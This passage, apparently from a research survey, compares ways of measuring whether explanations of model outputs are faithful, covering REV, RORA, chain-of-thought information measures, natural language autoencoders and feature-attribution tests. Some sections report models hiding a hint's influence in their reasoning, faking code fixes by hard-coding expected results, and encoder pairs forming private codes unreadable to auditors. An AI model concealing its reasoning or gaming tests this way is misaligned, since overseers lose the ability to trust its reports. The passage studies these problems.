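Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tried to remove the credit for restating the answer by changing what the reader already has. They combine the question and the answer into a "vacuous" explanation b, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then measure what the real explanation r adds:

REV(x, y, r) = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

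Here g and g′ are two evaluators, both fine-tuned from the language model T5 Large on correct answers and explanations written by people. One receives the explanation and the restatement, and the other receives only the restatement. A positive score means the explanation adds new support for the label, zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it counts against the label. An explanation of a wrong answer can also get a positive score if it supports that answer well.

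The main comparison used ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with five possible answers each. Two earlier metrics, LAS and RQ, measure how much an explanation improves the accuracy of a second model. All three metrics ranked explanations written by crowd workers highest, but LAS and RQ also gave high scores to the vacuous restatements, while REV gave them low ones. REV's definition almost guarantees low scores for restatements, so this result mainly confirms that the subtraction works as intended.

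The subtraction causes a problem when the evaluator can read the answer from the restatement. In the three-feature model, the vacuous explanation would be "a is 1, b is 0, c is 1 and the label is 1", which leaves no uncertainty about the label. REV is therefore zero for every explanation that does not mislead the evaluator, including the one that identifies the deciding bit.

### RORA: ignoring the words that leak the answer

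This is the central objection that Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) make in *RORA*. They keep the question x as the baseline, and try to remove the leaked label from the explanation instead. If R_L is the part of the explanation R that leaks the label, the quantity they want is

I_V(R without R_L → Y | X)

The leaking words are usually mixed up with the useful ones, and simply deleting them does not work well. RORA therefore trains an evaluator to ignore them, in three steps:

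1. A small text classifier learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. Integrated gradients then identify the words it relies on most across the whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues want this model to be weak, because a weak model should pick up shortcuts such as "the answer is True" but not real reasoning.
2. A second model rewrites those words once for every possible label and leaves the rest of the explanation alone. The correct label stays the same, so "the answer is False" now appears in some examples whose label is True.
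3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it towards predictions that are optimal for each version separately. The rewritten words no longer indicate the label reliably, so the evaluator should stop using them.

The RORA score is the average log probability that this evaluator gives the label, minus that of a model which sees only the question.

If the third step worked perfectly, the scores for the three-feature model, in bits, would be:

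| Explanation | Simple V-information | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The deciding bit is 1." | 0.266 | 0 | 0.266 |
| "The label is 1." | 0.734 | 0 | 0 |
| Both sentences | 0.734 | 0 | 0.266 |

The results on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps, follow much the same pattern. The human explanations there are lists of relevant facts. Jiang and colleagues also tested the same facts followed by the answer, a declarative restatement of the question and answer, and the bare answer:

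| Explanation | Simple V-information | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Facts and answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Restatement | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Answer only | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The figure of 0.673 is close to 0.693 nats, the maximum possible information about an evenly balanced true-or-false question. RORA is the only score that rates the facts above the bare answer, and it hardly changes when the answer is added after the facts. It also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges did, with GPT-4 first at 0.283 and Flan-T5 last at 0.061, whereas REV ranked Flan-T5 first.

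RORA treats whatever a weak classifier can exploit as a leak. It can therefore discard a good reason that is simple enough for that classifier to pick up. It can also miss a leak that is too subtle for the weak classifier but not for the evaluator, and the leak would still raise the explanation's score.

REV and RORA measure how much a text reveals about a label, not whether it reports the model's reasons, so neither tests faithfulness. Both use separate networks as evaluators, and neither runs the model that gave the answer. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but the accompanying text says, correctly, that her debts exceed her income. The text could score well because it is informative about the refusal, but it gives the wrong reason for the model's decision. Similarly, GPT-4's high score shows that it wrote useful arguments in 2024, but not that those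 arguments produced its answers.

### Does the chain of thought carry the answer?

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model generates before its answer. It is easier to test than an explanation written afterwards, because the steps are part of the model's input when it produces the answer. Researchers can change the steps, or block the model's access to them, and observe whether the answer changes.

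Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three requirements for a faithful chain:

- Sufficiency: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(answer | chain) is low.
- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so I(prompt; answer | chain) is near zero.
- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

The test for sufficiency uses a separate language model to predict the answer from the chain. For the other two criteria, one approach blocks attention to the prompt or to the chain while the model produces the answer, then measures the KL divergence from its normal output. Another uses gradients to measure how sensitive the answer is to each token, then computes the prompt's and the chain's shares of the total sensitivity.

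To check these measures, the researchers gave two models released in 2025 hard science questions with an added hint, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four stronger language models then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The KL measure of necessity ranked the models in the opposite order, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B showed the larger shift when it could not read its chain of thought.

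This is useful evidence against that KL measure but weaker evidence for the others. With only two models to rank, a meaningless measure would order them correctly half the time. The differences were statistically significant, but this shows only that the models differ on each measure, possibly for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

The first two requirements also fail to rule out restating the answer. Suppose a hint suggests B and the chain consists of "The answer is B." The chain settles the answer, so H(answer | chain) is zero. The prompt then has nothing left to add, because

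I(prompt; answer | chain) ≤ H(answer | chain)

If the model copies its final answer from the chain, changing the chain also changes the answer. The chain meets all three requirements without mentioning the hint. Perfect sufficiency implies perfect completeness when both refer to the same probabilities, although Jia and colleagues call the requirements logically independent. Their measures can still disagree in practice because only one uses an outside model.

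Models sometimes write chains of thought that work backwards from an answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares chains from models that could see the correct answer with chains from those that could not. Seeing the answer led models to state it early and then write towards it. The paper counts a chain as "answer-first" if the answer appears in the first 20% of the reasoning. Student models trained on the chains written with the answer in view did worse on new problems, even though they wrote longer chains. Checking where the answer first appears is therefore an easy way to supplement the entropy measures.

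Other measures hold different things fixed. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) includes an "information gain" test of how much conditioning on the question reduces uncertainty, where a high value suggests that the question shaped the reasoning. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look at each step in turn. They first work out which earlier steps are needed to justify it, then measure how much the model's prediction of that step depends on the remaining ones:

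I(step; other earlier steps | question, supporting steps)

Anything above zero is dependence that the text does not present as support. The score for the whole chain is the sum of this dependence over all the steps and the answer, divided by the total dependence on earlier steps. The score rose as intended when Liu and colleagues introduced hidden dependence. On mathematics and multi-step questions, unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty about that answer. Its relationship to correctness was weak or inconsistent, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the chain is faithful.

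| Measure | What it holds fixed | Problem it can detect | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(answer \| chain) | The chain | A chain too vague to settle the answer | A chain that only states the answer |
| I(prompt; answer \| chain) | The chain | An influence of the prompt that bypasses the chain | An undisclosed influence on the chain itself |
| Information gain in *FaithCoT-Bench* | The question | Reasoning unrelated to the question | An answer that ignores the reasoning |
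| Liu and colleagues' step measure | The question and the supporting steps | Reliance on steps not presented as support | An answer taken directly from the question |

The last row matters for hints because the hint is part of the question, which the step measure holds fixed. A model that ignores its own steps and copies the hint therefore shows no unfaithful dependence on this measure.

Some researchers use these quantities to train models as well as to test them. *CASE* (2026) changes the instruction, keeps the chain the same, and trains the model to give the same answer. This is meant to lower an upper bound on I(prompt; answer | chain), but the training has to use a substitute because the true probabilities are unknown. Jia and colleagues change how the model learns, for example by preventing training from reinforcing the direct path from prompt to answer. They trained small Gemma 3 models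 on arithmetic with hints and on code repair that the models could fake by hard-coding the expected results. The models then disclosed such shortcuts more openly in their chains. This is better evidence of improvement than a change in the gradient scores, because those scores are closely related to what the training altered.

### Describing activations in English

A chain of thought can only contain what the model writes down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to describe what is inside the model. Their method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the model. One, the verbaliser, receives the activations at one layer for one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other, the reconstructor, reads those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the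 activations. If h is the original vector, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

The method resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses English text in place of numerical features. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* post, an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

This criterion doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on another model's summaries of the preceding text. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the reconstruction, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original style. The score rose from about 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. The descriptions also became more informative, though sometimes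 only slightly. On one set of classification questions, accuracy based on the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the model's activations. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activations at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with the new rhyme. In another test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. Unlike reconstruction, these tests show that what the text describes can affect the output.

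In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the edit changes the model's choice but question whether it does so by changing the model's belief about rewards, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it. Šekrst and Geld argue that the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had stated that even numbers incur a penalty. The experiment shows a causal link between the internal state and the choice, but it doesn't settle whether that state is a belief, a record of the instructions or something else.

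### When false descriptions reconstruct well

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, and a false description can do that too. For example, if everyone in a building calls the lawyer on the third floor "the dentist", a letter addressed to "the dentist" will reach him even though the description is false.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (July 2026) tested this on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller language model. He took 1,517 specific claims from the autoencoder's descriptions, changed each one to a false alternative and ran the reconstructor again. A claim counts as "grounded" if changing it makes the reconstruction noticeably worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), but only about 2% of the claims were grounded. Paraphrasing the descriptions did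 little harm to the reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it. The score therefore seems to depend on the general subject of the text and very little on particular facts.

The figure of 2% is a lower bound, because the test misses many claims that matter. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, a similar test detected the topic only 28% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on the activations could recover few of the specific facts, which suggests that the activations did not contain most of them. The low figure therefore does not mean that the verbaliser ignored facts it could have reported. A false detail can still appear in a description without lowering its score.

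Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released reconstructor to choose between descriptions of an activation. This method selected the activation's own description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the original only in one false claim, it selected the original 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Denamganaï treats the original descriptions as true, but some of these comparisons may have been between two partly false texts.

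*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked descriptions from four released autoencoders against the text the model had read. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet a language model given only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. The descriptions therefore contained a lot of information along with many false details. The share of unsupported claims may overstate the errors, since a correct claim about what the model plans to write next would have no support in the earlier text.

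Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already reported many false claims in the explanations. They advise users to look for themes, to trust claims more if they recur across neighbouring tokens, and to confirm findings by other methods. They also found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The critics mostly agree with them about the facts but object to treating the score as a test of truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, but when Lek and colleagues retrained three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose along with reconstruction quality.

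Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, which point up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, which provides 1 bit of information. But the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the best possible squared error does not improve. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If that copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" helps by ruling out "up". On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. The reward still depends on predicting activations, so it can favour false wording that helps predict them.

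### Private codes and direct checks

The verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code, as L2X's selector and predictor did. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where he knew the true content of every activation. The reconstructor relied on false wording that meant something only to the two models. When he used a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

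Evidence from larger models is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled the paragraphs and translated them into French, and each change made reconstruction only slightly worse. Denamganaï also found no sign of a private code in the checkpoint he tested. The penalty for drifting from ordinary English may prevent one. However, a code based on word meanings, such as always writing "king" for "minister", could survive paraphrase and translation.

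Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the model being explained alongside small linear classifiers that learn to read chosen facts from its activations. This encourages the model to store those facts in a form that is easy to read. An auditor can then train a fresh classifier and compare its readings with the written description. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, such a classifier ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it. When an adversary chose false claims that kept the reconstruction score high, the figures were 95% with RECAP and 51%, about chance, without it.

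The written descriptions improved less. The share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to about 45%, so the classifier was a much better guide than the text. RECAP also covers only facts chosen in advance. It trains the model itself, so it can't help an auditor who has to leave the model unchanged. Even a correct reading shows only what an activation contains. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

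## Choosing between criteria that disagree

An explanation can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. Some of these conflicts come from measurement error, but many arise because the tests check different claims about the model.

### Keeping the selection and removing it

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two simple tests for explanations that select words from a text. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full text x. If r is the selection and x∖r is the text without it, then

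sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

Sufficiency tests whether the selected words are enough to support the prediction, and comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on them. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. If the probability is 0.85 with only four selected words and 0.3 with only the remaining words, the sufficiency score is 0.05 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.6. A lower score is better for sufficiency, but a higher score is better for comprehensiveness.

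Keeping only the selected words is the same as removing all the others, so a selection's sufficiency score equals the comprehensiveness score of the words outside it. An explanation does well on sufficiency if the words it leaves out matter little as a group, and well on comprehensiveness if the words it includes matter a lot as a group. It can do well on either criterion and badly on the other. If a review contains the word "wonderful" twice, for example, keeping one of the two may be enough for the prediction, yet removing it may change nothing because the other remains.

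For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They compared three such methods on seven datasets, using text classifiers from 2019. On five of the seven, gradients scored better than attention weights on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency. For film reviews, gradients scored 0.142 on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and attention scored 0.129. On sufficiency, where lower is better, gradients scored 0.112 and attention 0.097.

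These gaps are small, and on each dataset the same method came first on both tests (LIME on six datasets, gradients on the other). The choice of test would not have mattered to someone who only wanted the best of the three methods.

DeYoung and colleagues called how to measure faithfulness an open question and declined to favour any one metric. Researchers still use both tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies them to highlighted words in the text that a language model draws on, using log probabilities instead of probabilities.

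### Testing scores with infidelity

An explanation that gives every feature a score supports a more detailed claim, namely that the scores predict how the output changes when the input does. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the error in those predictions:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of scores, f is the model's output and I is a random change that the test subtracts from the input. The scores predict that the output will fall by φ·I, which is the sum of each feature's score times its change. Lower infidelity is better. (The agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues, described earlier, also compares predicted and observed changes.)

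The user chooses the distribution of the perturbation I, and this choice determines which explanation has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that if I is a tiny change to one feature, the best scores approach the gradient. If I sets one feature to zero, the best scores match occlusion, which records how far the output falls when each feature is missing. With a certain weighting over groups of features, the best scores are Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added.

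Two tests that are both called infidelity can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, as the three-feature model shows at the input (1, 1, 1). There, c points to a, so the output is 0.9. In one explanation, a has a score of 0.8 and the other two bits have 0. In a second, a and b have 0.4 each and c has 0. If the test replaces one randomly chosen bit with a coin toss, their infidelities are 0 and 0.053. If it replaces all three bits this way, their infidelities are 0.16 and 0.08.

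Infidelity can still track what a model relies on if the changes to the input separate the possibilities that matter. Yeh and colleagues made images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one classifier to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. They computed infidelity by removing one half at a time. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half each model used. With the explanation that minimised infidelity, they were right 88% of the time. With three other explanations, whose infidelities ranged from 0.35 to 0.55, they were right about half the time, no better than chance. However, the researchers knew in advance that the choice was between two halves, while an auditor usually doesn't know which possibilities to separate.

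### Comparing an input with other real inputs

The two measures from Dasgupta and colleagues, consistency and precision, avoid altered inputs altogether. Consistency concerns inputs that the method explains in the same way, and precision concerns every input to which the explanation applies. (Dasgupta and colleagues call precision "sufficiency", but it differs from DeYoung and colleagues' test of that name.)

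Precision and consistency treat encoding differently. The encoding selection in the three-feature model has a precision of only 0.75, but its consistency is perfect because every input with the explanation "a = 1" has an output of 0.9. Like FRESH, consistency credits the method for what its choice of features reveals.

Consistency and precision can be estimated only when explanations recur, because an explanation that occurs once in the data has nothing to be compared with. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if no explanation ever repeats, no finite sample can distinguish a method with perfect scores from one that scores 0.5. They tested a method that highlights every word of a film review. It has perfect consistency and precision by definition, but both estimates were 0 because no two reviews were identical. SHAP's consistency is also provably perfect, yet the estimates on six datasets were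 at most 0.03. Rounding numerical scores can help. When SHAP's scores were rounded to one decimal place, the estimate rose to 0.95 on census records but stayed at 0 on chess positions.

As a rough guide, the number of inputs has to be comparable to the number of different explanations. Explanations of long texts and photographs seldom meet this condition. The precision bounds from the Merlin-Arthur classifier don't require counting matching inputs, but they rely on assumptions that people usually can't check.

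The best method can also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues divided the census records into two groups with different shares of high earners and compared four explanation methods. Anchors, which searches for high-precision rules, had the highest consistency in one group (0.934), and rounded SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885). So even after an auditor chooses a criterion, the ranking of methods may not hold for new users.

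### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' rankings. Their example has four binary features, all equal to 1 in the input, and removing a feature sets it to 0. The model's score on the full input is 20. (Dividing everything by 20 turns the scores into probabilities.) They compare three explanations, and for sufficiency and comprehensiveness they select the two features with the highest scores:

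| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Selected features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation comes first on a different test. Removing the features one at a time lowers the model's score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, and the explanation in the top row predicts each of these drops exactly. But keeping only its two selected features leaves a score of 1, so they do almost nothing by themselves.

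Adding a feature never lowers the score of the model in the proof, so the reversals do not depend on features that work against each other. The proof gives only one example, so it does not show how often reversals happen. The results from DeYoung and colleagues suggest that sufficiency and comprehensiveness do reverse each other's rankings in practice, at least among methods with similar scores.

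The three-feature model at (1, 1, 1) is enough to show a reversal between these two tests. With fair coin tosses for the removed bits and the average output in place of m, the results are:

| Selection | Fall in output when only the selection stays (sufficiency) | Fall in output without the selection (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| a, c | 0 | 0.2 |
| a, b | 0 | 0.4 |

Keeping a and c preserves the output exactly, while keeping only a lowers the average output to 0.7, so {a, c} does better on sufficiency. Removing only a leaves c = 1, so the output depends entirely on the coin toss that replaces a, and its average falls to 0.5. Removing c as well makes the output depend on b half the time, and because b is still 1, the average is 0.7. Removing a alone therefore lowers the output more than removing both, so {a} does better on comprehensiveness.

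The last row shows a limit of both tests. Neither scores {a, c} above {a, b}, although the model's rule on this input is to check c and then return a. The two sets tie on sufficiency, and {a, b} does better on comprehensiveness. As with RDE, c appears unnecessary when a and b agree. Infidelity does not solve the problem, because under both versions in the calculation above, the best possible explanation gives c a score of 0.

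### A common form for the criteria

Shanklin and colleagues write eight criteria, including these three, in one general form:

faithfulness = A[ℓ(s(x), s(x′))]

where s is the model's score for the output, x is the explained input and x′ is an input to compare it with. Anyone who uses the form has three choices to make. They choose which inputs x′ to compare, a rule ℓ for judging the model's response to each one, and a way A of combining the judgements, usually an average. The explanation enters through the choice of x′ or through the rule. For comprehensiveness, x′ is the input without the selection and ℓ is the fall in the score. For infidelity, x′ is the input after a random change, and ℓ is the squared prediction error with a minus sign.

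The eight criteria fall into three groups. Some check whether an explanation's scores match changes in the model's output. Others disturb the important features and reward a large change in the output, and the rest keep those features and reward a small change. All eight use the model's own scores to evaluate an explanation, but they test different claims, so better measurement would not make them agree.

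The form covers tests that run a fixed model on altered inputs. ROAR does not fit because it retrains the model, and EVAL-X and STRIPE-X do not seem to fit because they rely on a separately trained evaluator. The form is therefore of little help in choosing between, say, comprehensiveness and a score based on conditional entropy.

### Does the advice settle the choice?

Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing a criterion by considering the form of the explanation and what it explains, the rules that govern what it has to disclose, and the purpose of the disclosure. They apply this approach to the notices that American lenders send to people they refuse. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for picking the reasons given in such a notice. The method takes the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant, and uses a version of Shapley values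 to divide it among factors such as credit history. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

The advice works well for choosing a reference applicant. The notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, which is a reason to compare the applicant with someone who was approved. One of the regulator's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The notice is also supposed to teach people where they fell short, and comparing them with someone who barely qualified does this better than comparing them with an ideal customer. Wells Fargo's method allows such a reference, although the researchers' illustration used a profile well above average on every factor.

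The advice does not settle what to do when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

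Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example but fail on others. For example, if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. Shanklin and colleagues treat this as a conflict between legitimate considerations and do not propose a rule to resolve it. They also leave the judging rule and the method of combining results for future work.

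So the advice narrows the choice without settling it, even in a case with detailed regulations. That is still useful, because it is easier to argue about which applicants to compare than about which metric measures "true" faithfulness. But the framework does little to stop a lender from computing several criteria and then finding a purpose that justifies the most flattering one. It seems sensible to require developers to state the claim, the test and the pass mark before they see any scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make a related proposal in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score features. They argue that every such method depends on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Reporting an assumption lets others challenge it but does not show that it is right.

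Opposite rankings matter mainly when someone needs a single winner. Otherwise, an auditor can set a separate threshold for each criterion and require an explanation to pass both. The credit rules, for example, require accurate reasons and also forbid leaving out a principal one. If an applicant has two problems and either would have led to a refusal, naming only one is sufficient but breaks the rule against omissions. A comprehensiveness test would reveal the omission, because removing the named problem would leave the refusal in place.

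### Behaviour or computation

Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity depend only on the model's outputs. Whether that is enough depends on what an explanation should be faithful to.

One view is that only input-output behaviour matters. Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance among the standard properties for methods that score features. It requires two models with the same output for every input to receive the same scores. A loan applicant's situation provides a good argument for this. If two systems would treat every possible application identically, any change the applicant made would have the same effect under both. An outside auditor can also usually observe only behaviour.

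By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of explanatory faithfulness covers a model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, because they want to explain how a network generalises to unseen inputs, which depends on the structure it learned in training. They compare a model known only by its outputs to an oracle, which people can trust because of its track record but not because of its reasoning.

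Two programs for the three-feature model illustrate the disagreement. The first reads c, then returns the probability for a if c is 1 and for b if c is 0. The second reads a and b first. If they are equal, it returns the probability for that value, and it reads c only if they differ. Both programs give the same output on all eight inputs, but on (1, 1, 1) the first uses a and c, while the second uses a and b.

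No test based on outputs can tell these programs apart. On the behavioural view, there is therefore nothing wrong with the result that {a, b} does at least as well as {a, c}, because a = 1 and b = 1 really do guarantee the output. On the computational view, {a, b} is correct for the second program and wrong for the first, and an auditor has to look inside to find out which one is running. (In a neural network, this can be hard even to define, since most networks process all their inputs in parallel and do not skip any.)

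The behavioural view seems right for many uses, provided that the explanation claims no more than the tests support. Even when researchers have tested only a claim about behaviour, such as "these values guarantee the output", readers are likely to hear a claim about computation, such as "the model used these features". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes faithfulness as how well an explanation matches the model's "internal decision process", but measures it with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The credit rules refer to factors "actually considered or scored", which also sounds more like a claim about computation.

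There is also a practical argument for the computational view. Auditors can test only a sample of inputs, and two models that agree on the sample may differ elsewhere. Knowing how a model computes its output can show auditors where to look for such differences. However, checking internal steps is harder than comparing outputs, because it requires access to the model and a reliable account of what its activations represent. The methods in earlier sections provide only part of that account.

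### Matching the test to the claim

The table lists claims an explanation may include, each with a test that could refute it. Passing the test does not prove the claim.

| Claim | Test, and the result that counts against the claim | What the test leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| The selected features are enough for this output | Sufficiency, or RDE's distortion: the output changes a lot when the other features are replaced | Whether the model uses these features, and whether another selection does as well |
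| The output depends on the selected features | Comprehensiveness: the output hardly changes without them | Which of the selected features matter; the test can also fail a feature the model uses if another one can replace it |
| The scores predict how the output changes | Infidelity: the predicted and observed changes differ | Changes of a kind the test did not include, and whether training prepared the model for the altered inputs (validity) |
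| Inputs with these feature values get the same class | Precision: many matching inputs get another class | Whether the model uses these features or others correlated with them, and what happens in a different population |
| Inputs with the same explanation get the same class | Consistency: their classes differ | Encoding, and explanations that never recur |
| The choice of features gives nothing away | STRIPE-X: the score is below −H(Y) | Weak encoding, encoding spread over many selections, and whether the model uses the features shown |
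| Every edge in the displayed picture comes from the photograph | Hallucination score: the explanation has many new edges | New shapes made from real edges, and whether the classifier needs them |
| The text mentions what influenced the answer | Change one suspected influence: the answer changes, but the text never mentions it | Influences that nobody thought to change |
| The model computes its output by these steps | Change one internal step: the output does not respond as the explanation predicts | Steps and inputs that nobody tested |
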